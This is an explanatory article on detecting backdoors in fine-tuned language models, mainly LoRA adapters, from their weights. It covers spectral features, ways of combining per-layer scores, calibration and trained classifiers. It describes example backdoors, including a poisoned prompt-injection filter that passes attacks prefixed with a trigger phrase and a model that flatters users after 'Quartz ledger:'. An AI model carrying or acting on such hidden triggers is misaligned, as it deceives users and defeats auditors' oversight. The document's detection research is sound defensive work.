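# Detecting hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models from their weights, layer by layer

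## What fine-tuning changes and what a detector can measure

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. It adapts the model to a particular job, such as classifying messages or writing code, by changing its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Fine-tuning can also install a hidden behaviour, meaning something the model does only under narrow conditions or conceals when questioned. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately tied to a particular input, called the trigger. What the model does when the trigger appears is called the payload. Fine-tuning installs a backdoor by changing the weights, so an auditor who compares the fine-tuned weights with the original ones may find signs of it without knowing the trigger.

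Models with hidden behaviours typically reach users as downloads. Much fine-tuning is shared as adapters, small files of weights added to a base model whose own weights stay frozen. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes a developer who downloads an adapter to protect an application against prompt injection (text meant to make a language model abandon its instructions). The adapter labels each message INJECTION or BENIGN, but its publisher has slipped some poisoned examples into the training data. These are real injection attempts that open with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and are labelled BENIGN. The adapter does well on the standard test set, but anyone who knows the phrase can put it in front of an attack and get past the filter.

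Good test scores are weak evidence that an adapter is safe, because the publisher could have run the same tests before uploading it. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) defines a backdoored model as one that behaves like a clean model unless the input contains a trigger, when it produces the attacker's chosen output, so tests without the trigger would miss the backdoor. The publisher cannot alter the base model undetected, since anyone can check that file against its published fingerprint, so any changes the publisher made must be in the adapter.

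### Layers, matrices and the weight difference

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and every layer has an attention part and an MLP part. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their output to the running vector instead of replacing it, and the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives the update as two steps:

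x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

A later layer receives the sum of everything that earlier layers contributed. This matters for detection because the same payload could come from a backdoor in one layer or from small contributions spread over twenty.

Most of the weights in a layer are in a few large matrices, each called a projection. Attention has four. The query and key matrices together set how strongly each token draws on the others, the value matrix sets what it takes from them, and the output matrix turns the result into something the layer can add to the running vector. The MLP has two matrices in older designs and three, named gate, up and down, in many newer ones. Lelle's main base model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, has seven projections in each of its 28 layers, or 196 in total, and an auditor can measure each one. A site is a place where someone takes a score, whether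 a single matrix or a group of matrices in one layer.

Activations are the intermediate vectors that the model computes while it runs. They depend on the input, whereas the weights are the same for every input. The link between the two is short enough to write down. If W_base is a matrix in the base model and W_post is the same matrix after fine-tuning, the weight difference is

ΔW = W_post − W_base

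and, as Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, set out, an activation a that enters this matrix comes out changed by exactly ΔW·a. (That holds for a fixed a. Deeper in the stack the activation itself has already shifted, because fine-tuning changed the earlier layers too.) Activations may therefore show nothing odd until the trigger, or something close to it, is in the input. ΔW contains the backdoor's machinery all the time. The drawback is that ΔW also contains everything else the model learned in fine-tuning, and most of that is the ordinary task.

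LoRA, the commonest kind of adapter, restricts what ΔW can look like. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the base matrix, which has d rows and k columns, and train two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The change is their product,

ΔW = BA

and r is the rank, the number of independent directions the change can use. For a square matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 a full update has 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 16 have 131,072 between them. Training starts with B at zero, so the adapter at first does nothing, and a constant α/r scales the product whenever the model uses it. An auditor who forgets the constant gets the size of ΔW wrong and its shape right.

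The low rank helps a detector because, at rank 16, the intended task and any backdoor must fit into sixteen directions per matrix. But the two may share directions, which makes them harder to separate. Other adapters need different handling. DoRA, for example, adds BA to the base matrix and then rescales the columns, so its true ΔW is the merged matrix minus the base matrix, not just BA. Full fine-tuning updates every weight directly, so ΔW can only be computed by subtraction, and its rank has no such cap.

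### Singular values and the features built on them

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is too big to judge by eye, and the individual entries mean little. Singular values give a compact description of what the matrix does. The singular value decomposition splits ΔW into a sum of simple operations,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each term takes the part of the incoming activation that lies along the direction v, multiplies it by σ, and outputs the result along the direction u. The σ's are the singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. A large σ₁ means that inputs along v₁ produce a large output along u₁. If v₁ matched the activation that a trigger phrase produces, the first term would change the output for triggered text but have almost no effect on ordinary text whose activations have only a small component along v₁.

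The singular values of ΔW can be computed without building the full matrix. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) factors B and the transpose of A each into an orthonormal part, which preserves lengths, and a small r by r remainder. Multiplying one remainder by the transpose of the other gives an r by r matrix with the same non-zero singular values as ΔW. For a rank-16 adapter, that means decomposing a 16 by 16 matrix.

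Four spectral features, numbers computed from the singular values, come up again and again in this literature:

- The norm (in full, the Frobenius norm) is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²), which equals the square root of the sum of all squared entries of ΔW. It measures how much the matrix moved. Lelle divides it by the square root of rows times columns so that matrices of different shapes are comparable.
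- Concentration is σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ), the largest singular value's share of the total. Near 1, a single direction dominates the change.
- Spectral entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share σᵢ / Σσ and the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when one direction has everything and reaches log r when all r directions are equal.
- Stable rank is (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / σ₁², a count of directions that gives weak ones little weight.

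Stable rank exists because ordinary rank is fragile. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) point out in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* that a tiny disturbance can change a matrix's rank but barely moves its stable rank, which always lies between 1 and the rank. In their example, each singular value is half the one before, so the matrix has full rank whatever its size, but its stable rank never exceeds 4/3. A trained rank-16 adapter will nearly always have rank exactly 16, so ordinary rank is useless as a clue to hidden behaviours.

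A small example shows how the features behave. The first two rows of the table have the same total, 8.

| Singular values | Norm | Concentration | Entropy | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 1 | 6.16 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| 3, 3, 2 | 4.69 | 0.375 | 1.08 | 2.44 |
| 12, 2, 2 | 12.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| 3, 3, 2, 0.5 | 4.72 | 0.35 | 1.24 | 2.47 |

An update with one strong direction has high concentration, low entropy and a stable rank close to 1. Doubling every value, as in the third row, doubles the norm but does not change the other three measures. A higher learning rate or longer training can enlarge an update in much the same way, so a large norm alone is weak evidence of a backdoor.

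There are two arguments for why a backdoor might show up in these measurements. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reason that a backdoor is a simple rule, such as outputting "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears, and that a simple rule needs few directions and may dominate the update. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) add in *Z-PEFT* that a backdoor has to override what the model would otherwise do, while honest training mostly extends it. Both arguments are plausible but inconclusive. A narrow honest task might also need few directions. In the last row of the table, the backdoor adds one weak direction to the (3, 3, 2) update, which lowers concentration and raises entropy, the opposite of what the simple-rule idea predicts. Only experiments can establish which way a feature moves, and in which matrices.

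Both teams use kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute it over the entries of ΔW and Pitzalis and colleagues over the singular values, so the two numbers are not comparable.

### What an auditor wants to know, and has to work with

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives the example of a small model that learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But when the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. The example separates three questions an auditor might ask: whether the model has a hidden behaviour, which phrase triggers it, and what the model does when the phrase appears.

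These are separate questions, and answering one may leave the others open. A detector can flag the model as suspicious without revealing anything about the trigger phrase or the flattery it produces. Someone choosing between two free adapters may need nothing more, since they can discard a flagged one. A company that has used the adapter for six months will want to know the trigger, so it can search its logs, and the payload, so it can judge the damage. Finding the trigger does establish that a backdoor exists, provided the auditor is allowed to run the model to confirm it.

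The auditor's options depend on access. An auditor with only the weights computes features from the suspect model's files. A LoRA file contains B and A, so the auditor can compute ΔW from it directly; for a full fine-tune, the auditor also needs the base model's weights. Sun and colleagues assume weights-only access and give their defender no knowledge of the training data, the trigger or even the task. However, their detector needs a labelled collection of clean and backdoored adapters, which someone has to train beforehand.

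A clean reference set, meaning ordinary fine-tunes of the same base model, shows what is normal. Suppose five clean fine-tunes have an average concentration of 0.40 at some site, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A suspect at 0.75 is then seven standard deviations above average, which is far more informative than 0.75 alone. But five models give only a rough standard deviation, and the comparison can mislead if the suspect's maker used a different rank or learning rate. Khilar's auditor uses the base model and at least five clean fine-tunes, and never runs the suspect.

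A detector that can run the suspect model can also measure its activations and answers. Running the model takes computing time, which adds up over thousands of adapters, and the model may do something harmful on an input nobody has thought of.

The trigger is hard to find by running the model. The tokenizer in Khilar's example has 49,152 tokens and splits "Quartz ledger:" into four of them. There are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four tokens, and trying them all at a thousand prompts a second would take about 185 million years. Practical searches try only likely phrases, or use the model's gradients (which indicate how a small change of input would alter the output) to find inputs that produce suspicious behaviour. But the auditor also has to recognise that behaviour, and usually does not know the payload either. A tester who typed "Quartz ledger:" before a question with no suggested answer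 would see nothing wrong.

### Measuring the attack and measuring the detector

Clean accuracy and attack success rate describe the backdoored model itself. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts the model answers correctly, which a stealthy attack leaves roughly unchanged. Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. It is worth checking in any detection study, because researchers often label a model "backdoored" based on its training data. If the poisoning failed, the model has the label but not the behaviour, and it is unclear what counts as a correct detection.

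The main measure of the detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the share of all pairs of one backdoored and one clean model in which the backdoored model has the higher score, with ties counting half. Five backdoored and four clean models make 20 pairs, so if the backdoored model scores higher in 18 and lower in 2, the AUROC is 0.90. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. A value well below 0.5 means the score is informative but tends to be higher for clean models.

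AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks models, but an auditor judging a single adapter needs a threshold to decide whether to flag it. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that score above the threshold, and the true positive rate, or recall, is the share of backdoored models that do. At a false positive rate of 1%, scanning 10,000 clean adapters produces about 100 false alarms. A small test set can't rule out a much higher rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on four clean models, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level. With fifty clean models and no false alarms, the limit is about 6%.

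Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues choose the threshold, a step called calibration, using labelled adapters that they keep out of the final test. If the clean and backdoored scores do not overlap, they set the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest backdoored score. If the scores overlap, they choose the threshold that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. When Pitzalis and colleagues report accuracy, they instead set the threshold using the known number of backdoored adapters in the test set. They do this to judge the scores separately from the choice of threshold, but an auditor in the field does not have that number. Their accuracy figures therefore measure how well the scores separate clean from backdoored adapters, and a detector in real use could be less accurate.

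A detector can have an AUROC of 1 and still be useless at its old threshold. If a new training recipe doubles every model's score, the order within the new group stays the same, but the old threshold may now flag every model, including the clean ones.

All these rates are proportions of models. The auditor decides whether to load an adapter, so each adapter is one case, and the measurements from its 196 sites have to be combined into a single score. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor instead runs while a model is in use and flags individual prompts that activate something fine-tuning introduced. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags, so a rate of 1% means one interruption per hundred harmless prompts. This doesn't measure how often a clean model would be flagged. Ten thousand prompts run through one backdoored model still count as only one case when the question is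 whether to load an adapter.

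## How scores from many layers become one verdict

A combining rule is a formula that turns the scores from an adapter's many sites into one score for the whole model. Statisticians have long worked on the same problem in genetics, where researchers measure thousands of genes to learn whether any differ between sick and healthy people. No rule is best for every backdoor, because each rule works well only for certain patterns of change across the layers.

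### Putting the layers on one scale

Raw scores from different layers are rarely comparable. Suppose the norm of ΔW in clean fine-tunes averages 1.0 in layer 3, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 5.0 in layer 28, with a standard deviation of 1.0. A suspect model with norms of 1.2 and 5.0 is ten standard deviations too high in layer 3. The maximum raw norm would miss this anomaly because it is still layer 28's 5.0. The mean would miss it too, because it rises only from 3.0 to 3.1, which is well within layer 28's ordinary variation.

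The remedy is to standardise each layer before combining anything:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

Here xᵢ is the suspect model's raw score in layer i, and mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of clean models' scores in that layer. If backdoors lower a feature, as the simple-rule argument implies for entropy, the auditor flips the sign so that a high z is always suspicious. If the direction is unknown, the auditor can use the absolute value of z.

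The mean and standard deviation must come from models other than the suspect. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2015) analyse gene data by subtracting the mean over all genes and dividing by the standard deviation. This does little harm with 3,571 genes of which only a few matter. Doing the same with the 32 layers of one suspect would remove any shift that all the layers share, and the mean layer score would be zero for every model, clean or backdoored.

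Further rescaling can also make results worse. Khilar standardised scores against clean models, but the highest clean-model score still varied 16-fold between sites, from 0.9 to 14.7. Dividing each site's score by its clean maximum cut trigger recovery on ordinary backdoors from 8 of 8 models to 3 of 8. The sites that changed most in clean fine-tuning also had the strongest trigger signal, so the division reduced the signal along with the noise.

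### The combining rules

Take n sites with standardised scores z₁ to zₙ. The mean is

z̄ = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n

and it suits a backdoor that raises most sites a little. Random ups and downs partly cancel in the average, but a shift that the sites have in common does not. The maximum, M = max zᵢ, suits a backdoor that raises at least one site a lot, and the other sites matter only because any of them might be high by chance.

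The spread is the standard deviation of the scores across the sites of one model:

spread = √( Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / (n − 1) )

The spread of scores across layers rises when a backdoor makes a few layers' scores stand out, or raises some scores while lowering others. It stays the same if every score shifts by the same amount.

Rank consensus uses only the order of the scores. At each site the auditor ranks the suspect among the clean models, then averages the ranks or counts the sites where the suspect comes first. With five clean models, a clean suspect has a one in six chance of coming first at any site, so about 5 first places across 32 sites are normal. Ranking keeps a site with an unusual scale from distorting the result, but a score of 2 and a score of 20 may both count as a first place, so the method assumes that the signal recurs at many sites. Khilar tried rank consensus for finding trigger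 words, and it did worse than taking the maximum because words spelled like the trigger scored high at the same sites.

The next two rules work with p-values. The p-value pᵢ is the probability that a clean model scores at least zᵢ at that site. If clean scores follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), a score of 1.645 has a p-value of 0.05 and a score of 4 has one of about 0.00003. Fisher's method adds up their logarithms:

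F = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

When the model is clean and its sites are independent, Fisher's statistic F follows the chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, which gives the threshold. A site with a p-value of 0.5 adds 1.4 to the total, and one with a p-value of 0.00003 adds about 21. One extreme site therefore counts for much more than it does in the mean, but the combined noise from all the other sites can still hide it. Fisher's method works best when many sites carry some evidence.

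Higher criticism covers the case in between, where several sites are somewhat high and none is extreme. The idea goes back to the statistician John Tukey, who told of a young researcher delighted to find 11 significant results at the 5% level among 250 tests. Chance alone would have produced 12.5. Tukey suggested measuring how far the share of significant results exceeds the share expected by chance. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, do this at every significance level up to a limit, typically one half, and keep the largest excess. With the p-values sorted from smallest to largest, the statistic is

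HC = max over i ≤ n/2 of √n · (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √( p₍ᵢ₎ (1 − p₍ᵢ₎) )

Suppose the five smallest p-values among 32 layers are 0.004, 0.008, 0.012, 0.016 and 0.02. By chance, we would expect 0.64 layers at or below 0.02, but there are five. The formula at i = 5 gives 5.657 × (0.156 − 0.02) / 0.14, or about 5.5. Donoho and Jin's 2015 simulations put the 5% critical value between 4.7 and 4.8 for anything from 1,000 to 125,000 tests, though an auditor with 32 layers should still simulate it. If the critical value for 32 layers is similar, higher criticism would flag this model. The maximum would not, because it needs one p-value under 0.0016, as the worked example below shows.

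A single tiny p-value can make the higher criticism statistic very large even in clean data, so a 1% false positive rate requires a critical value of about 10. Donoho and Jin often recommend ignoring p-values below 1/n, which lowers the 5% critical value to about 3.2. This is sensible with a million tests, but with 32 layers it discards every p-value below 1/32, or about 0.031, including the strongest evidence a single layer could offer.

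Their theory gives a rough guide to which rule suits which backdoor. Suppose that n^(1−β) of the n sites carry a shift of √(2r ln n), so that a larger β means fewer affected sites and a larger r means a stronger shift. In the limit of very many sites, detection is possible only if r exceeds

β − ½ when β is between ½ and ¾

(1 − √(1−β))² when β is between ¾ and 1

Higher criticism succeeds wherever detection is possible. The maximum has to meet the lower formula at every β, so it is less sensitive than higher criticism when β is below ¾. With a million sites and β = 0.6, about 250 sites carry the signal. By the two formulas, the smallest detectable shift is then 1.66 standard deviations for higher criticism and 1.93 for the maximum, so higher criticism's advantage is modest. Fisher's method fails if β is above ½ and r is at most 1.

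The dividing lines fall at the fourth root and the square root of n. For 32 layers these are about 2 and 6. For Lelle's 196 sites they are about 4 and 14, so the theory, taken literally, implies that an auditor should prefer the maximum for up to 4 affected sites, higher criticism for 4 to 14, and the mean beyond that. But the theory describes very large n, and Donoho and Jin leave open how well it fits small samples, so it is safer to work out a small case directly.

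### A worked example with 32 layers

Suppose a model has 32 layers whose scores are independent and standard normal in clean models, and the auditor accepts a 5% false positive rate.

The mean of 32 independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√32, or 0.177, so the threshold is 1.645 × 0.177 = 0.291. If a backdoor raises one layer's score by 4, the expected mean rises by 4/32 = 0.125. The threshold is still (0.291 − 0.125) / 0.177 = 0.94 standard deviations above the expected mean, so with normally distributed scores the detection rate is about 17%. If the backdoor raises all 32 scores by 0.7, the expected mean also rises by 0.7. The threshold is then 2.31 standard deviations below the expected mean, and the detection rate is 99%.

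When the verdict depends on the maximum score, the threshold c must be high enough that all 32 scores stay below it in 95% of clean models. Since the layers are independent, each score must stay below c with probability 0.95^(1/32) = 0.9984, which makes c equal to 2.95. If one layer is shifted by 4, its score exceeds c about 85% of the time, and the other 31 layers raise the chance of detection to 86%. If all 32 layers are shifted by 0.7, each score exceeds c only 1.2% of the time, and the chance that at least one does is about 33%.

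The rule that catches 99% of one kind of backdoor catches only 17% of the other. Fisher's method falls between the two, catching about 48% of backdoors that shift a single layer and 98% of those that shift every layer. It can still detect a single-layer shift of 4 because that is above √(2 ln 32) = 2.63, the limit below which the theory says it must fail. Testing the spread of the scores catches 52% of the single-layer backdoors but only 5% of those that shift every layer, which is the same as the false positive rate.

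An auditor who knew in advance which layer's score the backdoor had shifted by 4 could ignore the other 31 layers. The threshold would then be 1.645 and the detection rate 99%. When the auditor doesn't know the layer, the detection rate is 13 percentage points lower using the maximum score across layers and 82 points lower using the mean.

### When layers rise and fall together

Independence is the least realistic assumption in the example. Layers train together on the same data at the same learning rate, so a clean fine-tune that trained for longer may well have a larger norm in every layer. If each pair of layers has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean is

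(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For 32 layers with a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the mean score is 10.3/32 = 0.322, compared with 0.031 for independent layers. The standard deviation rises from 0.177 to 0.567, and the threshold from 0.291 to 0.933. A shift of 0.7 in every layer then falls 0.41 standard deviations below the threshold, and thresholding the mean detects about 34% of backdoored models instead of 99%.

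Averaging these 32 correlated layers reduces the variance only as much as averaging about three independent ones (32/10.3). Adding layers would hardly help, because the variance of the mean cannot fall below 0.3. Even with unlimited layers, the detection rate would reach only 36%. An auditor who didn't notice the correlation and kept the old threshold of 0.291 would flag 30% of clean models.

Correlation between layers lowers the threshold for the maximum rule slightly, from 2.95 to about 2.88, because there are fewer independent chances of a high score. It helps the spread rule when a single layer stands out, because subtracting the layers' mean cancels whatever they have in common. All the rates below assume that the auditor has reset the threshold to keep false positives at 5%.

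| Backdoor's effect | Correlation between layers | Mean | Maximum | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer raised by 4 | 0 | 17% | 86% | 52% |
| One layer raised by 4 | 0.3 | 8% | 87% | 73% |
| All layers raised by 0.7 | 0 | 99% | 33% | 5% |
| All layers raised by 0.7 | 0.3 | 34% | 25% | 5% |

The mean has a large advantage on widespread backdoors only when the layers' scores are close to independent. At a correlation of 0.3, it beats the maximum by just nine points, and no rule in the table does well.

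### Finding the right threshold for a maximum

If a model's 32 scores are independent and normal, an auditor who compares the highest with 1.645, the 5% threshold for one score, will flag 1 − 0.95³², or 81%, of clean models. The threshold should instead come from the null distribution of the highest score, which is its distribution across clean models. The same calculation gives this distribution when the scores are independent and normal. When they are correlated, it sets the threshold too high, and the auditor misses some backdoored models that a correct threshold would have caught.

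Westfall and Young described a way round this in 1993, now called the max-T procedure. In a genetic study, the researcher shuffles the labels "sick" and "healthy" among the patients while leaving each patient's own measurements together. Shuffling breaks any link between genes and disease, but genes that rise and fall together still do. The researcher then tests every gene again, writes down the largest test statistic, and repeats the whole process many times. The recorded maxima show how high the maximum goes by chance, with the correlations built in. As *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (2016) sets out, after B shuffles the researcher picks the cut-off c so that

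(number of shuffles whose maximum reaches c + 1) / (B + 1) ≤ α

where α is the false positive rate the researcher will accept.

Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, explain the gain by saying that many correlated tests carry the information of fewer "effective" ones. If the 32 layers form eight blocks of four, with identical scores within each block, there are really only eight tests. A layer then needs a p-value of 1 − 0.95^(1/8) = 0.0064 instead of 0.0016, and the score threshold falls from 2.95 to 2.49. The auditor doesn't have to know about the blocks, because the recorded maxima already reflect them. Meinshausen and colleagues prove that the procedure's threshold approaches the best possible single threshold as the number of tests grows, if the correlations stay within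 fairly small blocks and few of the tests carry a real effect.

An auditor with one suspect and a clean reference set can apply the same idea by treating each clean model in turn as the suspect. The auditor scores it against the other clean models and records its maximum score over all sites, then compares the real suspect's maximum with these maximums. Khilar calibrates a maximum over sites in a similar way, using pairs of clean fine-tunes.

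The comparison is valid only if a clean suspect would be exchangeable with the reference models, so that swapping them would make no systematic difference. A suspect with a different rank or learning rate breaks that condition. To say which layers are abnormal, rather than just that the model is, the auditor needs a further assumption. This is usually that a backdoor in one layer doesn't change how the other layers' p-values are distributed when those layers are clean, which is doubtful for layers that train together.

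The number of clean models limits how low the false positive rate can be set. If a clean suspect is exchangeable with B clean models, its maximum score is the highest of the B + 1 with probability 1/(B + 1). Five clean models therefore cannot support a false positive rate below 17%, and a rate of 5% requires at least 19 clean models. Five models form ten pairs, but each model appears in four of them, so the pairs are not independent.

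Assuming that clean scores are normally distributed avoids the limit in theory, but each layer's mean and standard deviation are still hard to estimate from few clean models. If the auditor estimates both from five clean models, the 5% threshold for the maximum over 32 independent layers rises from 2.95 to about 6.9 standard deviations. The rule then detects only about 21% of backdoors that shift one layer by 4 standard deviations, compared with 86% when the mean and standard deviation are known exactly. With twenty clean models, the threshold is about 3.4 and the detection rate is about 70%. The suspect in the earlier example, which scored seven standard deviations above the mean of five clean fine-tunes, would barely exceed the five-model threshold if that were its highest score across 32 layers.

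An assumed null distribution can also be badly wrong. When Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to a leukaemia data set, simulated normal scores gave a p-value of about 0.00005. Shuffling the real measurements gave a p-value of about 0.01, 200 times larger. They shuffled each gene separately, so even the second figure doesn't account for correlation between genes.

### Giving every score to a classifier

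The remaining option is to skip the fixed formula and let a classifier learn one. The auditor places all the scores side by side in a fixed order and trains on adapters with known labels. Logistic regression, the simplest common choice, computes

P(backdoored) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_d f_d)))

where the f's are the d features and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The mean is a special case in which every weight is equal. A trained classifier can also give more weight to the layers that matter, or use a negative weight to subtract noise that several layers share.

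A trained classifier relies on the signal appearing at the same sites in new adapters as in its training set. If every backdoor in training shifted layer 7's score by 4, the classifier could use layer 7 alone and come close to the 99% in the worked example. If a new attack shifted layer 12's score instead, that classifier would flag backdoored models no more often than clean ones. The mean and the maximum would work as well as before, because neither depends on which layer's score shifted.

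Side-by-side features also multiply quickly. Pitzalis and colleagues compute 16 features separately for each attention head, one of the parallel units into which a layer's attention is divided. In Llama-2 7B they do this for the query update, the value update and the sum of the two. With 32 layers, 3 projections (counting the sum as one) and 32 heads, that gives

32 × 3 × 32 × 16 = 49,152 inputs

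Labelled adapters are much scarcer. Pitzalis and colleagues had 850 for training in one experiment, and other auditors may have a few hundred.

With more inputs than adapters, a linear classifier can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that the classifier can detect backdoors. Some useless features will also look useful by chance. With 200 clean and 200 backdoored adapters and 49,152 independent features of pure noise, the best feature would have an AUROC of about 0.62 on the training set. With 50 adapters of each kind, it would be about 0.75.

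There are fewer distinct features than the count suggests, because many repeat each other. Among the 16, energy is the square of the norm, and effective rank is the exponential of spectral entropy. Pitzalis and colleagues also penalise the sum of the classifier's squared weights (L2 regularisation), which discourages it from relying heavily on any input that helps only slightly. They choose the penalty's strength by cross-validation, training on part of the training set and checking on the rest. These measures reduce overfitting, but the classifier still cannot learn about a kind of backdoor that is missing from its training data.

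The other way to limit the inputs is to use fewer sites. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues take five features from each of four attention projections in a single layer, so their classifier has 20 inputs for 500 labelled adapters. Overfitting is then much less of a concern, but the method works only if the backdoor leaves a trace in the chosen layer.

### Picking the best layer after seeing the results

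Computing the AUROC for every layer on the test models and reporting only the best inflates the result, because the highest of 32 scores is likely to be high by chance. On the earlier test set of five backdoored and four clean models, a useless layer reaches an AUROC of 0.90 or better about 3% of the time. With 32 independent useless layers, there is a 64% chance that at least one does, and reporting only that layer would make the detector look good.

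Larger test sets reduce the problem but don't remove it. With 20 models of each kind, the best of 32 useless layers has an AUROC of about 0.69 on average, or about 0.72 if the researcher also decides afterwards whether high or low scores are suspicious. Choosing among features, projections and combining rules has the same effect. Four features, seven projections and four rules make 112 combinations, not counting the choice of layer.

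Researchers can avoid mistaking luck for performance by making every choice on one set of models and testing the detector on another. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, for example, run their finished detector only once on the test set. When a study has too few models to split, researchers can repeat the whole search with shuffled labels, as in the max-T method, to see how well the best layer scores by chance.

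The bias can also enter through design decisions, where it is harder to spot. Khilar scans layers 0 to 8 and admits choosing that range already knowing that one attack, which leaves layers 0 to 5 untouched, left a signal in layers 6 and 8. The range is fitted to that attack, so detecting the attack is weak evidence that the range is right. Khilar also notes that the models used to choose between rules for selecting sites cannot also be used as evidence for the chosen rule.

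### Predictions that experiments can check

If a backdoor sits in a few sites, the maximum score should detect it better than the mean, and excluding those sites should lower the AUROC to near 0.5. If the backdoor is spread thinly over the whole model, the mean should detect it better than the best single layer, provided the researcher chose that layer using other models, and removing any one layer should make little difference.

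Averaging scores from more layers should help less and less when the scores are correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, most of the benefit comes from the first dozen layers. If the AUROC keeps rising until the last layer is added, that would suggest the layers provide largely separate evidence.

The spread of the layer scores should detect a backdoor better than their mean when the backdoor raises some scores and lowers others, because those changes cancel in the mean. Clean adapters trained at an unusually high learning rate are a useful check on this comparison. If the higher rate raises all the layer scores by about the same amount, only the mean will wrongly flag these adapters.

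A classifier trained on the scores from every site should do best on new adapters made the same way as its training examples. If a different attack, task or training recipe moves the signal to other layers, the classifier should lose more accuracy than the mean or maximum score would, and the loss should be even larger if it was trained on few adapters.

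## Classifiers trained on labelled adapters

Researchers who make both clean and backdoored adapters can label them and use them to train a classifier. Teams that have done this report accuracy close to 100% on new adapters made the same way. But clean and backdoored adapters may differ in more than the backdoor, and the classifier could be picking up on those other differences, so how each team made its adapters matters as much as the accuracy.

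### Why a backdoor might leave a simple trace

The idea that a backdoor stands out along a few directions predates LoRA. In *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) credit it to Tran, Li and Madry's *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), which found that poisoned training examples are outliers in the covariance of a network's features (the way its activations vary together across examples). Someone screening downloaded adapters does not have the training examples, and a pattern in activations does not necessarily reappear in ΔW.

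There is still a plausible reason to look for one, since a single term σuvᵀ is enough for a backdoor if v matches the activation that the trigger produces, u leads to the payload and σ is large enough. However, ΔW also has to encode the ordinary task, so the backdoor's term may not be the largest.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also cite *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) as evidence that a backdoor dominates the update, but that paper tests whether fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor already planted in the base model. With LoRA, the backdoor usually stays. In one test on a LLaMA model that classified film reviews, with the rare token "mn" as the trigger, the attack success rate was still 100% after clean LoRA training, compared with 34% after full fine-tuning.

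Their explanation is that LoRA updates are weak. The largest singular value of the update, σ_Δ, is far smaller than that of the base matrix, σ_pre. For a single linear layer they prove that the update overrides the backdoor once the constant s that multiplies it satisfies

s > ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr) × σ_pre / σ_Δ

ρ_bd measures how strongly the base matrix favours the attacker's answer on a triggered input, ρ_cl how strongly the update favours the right answer on a clean one, and ρ_tr how much the trigger can disturb the update's effect. The result requires ρ_cl to exceed ρ_tr. If ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_cl − ρ_tr is 0.25 and σ_pre is 20 times σ_Δ, then s must exceed 40. When Luong and Chen scaled up trained updates, the attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first, then dropped sharply, although a scale of 128 also reduced accuracy on clean text.

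Similar reasoning applies, in reverse, to a backdoored adapter on a clean base model. Suppose the base model favours the right answer by a margin m on a triggered input of length 1. In a single linear layer, the adapter can shift the gap between two answers by at most √2·s·σ_Δ, so the backdoor can change the answer only if s·σ_Δ is at least m/√2. But a real adapter can spread the change over 28 or 32 layers, with a small singular value in each, and a harmless task may also need large singular values. Luong and Chen measured no backdoored adapters, so their results support the expected trace only by analogy.

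### PEFTGuard and its 13,300 adapters

Sun and colleagues avoid guessing which features matter. Their detector, PEFTGuard, computes the full product BA for the query and value matrices of every layer and stacks the results. For Llama-2 7B, that makes 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or just over a billion numbers per adapter. The stack takes far more memory than B and A, but it has the same shape whether the adapter's rank is 8 or 256.

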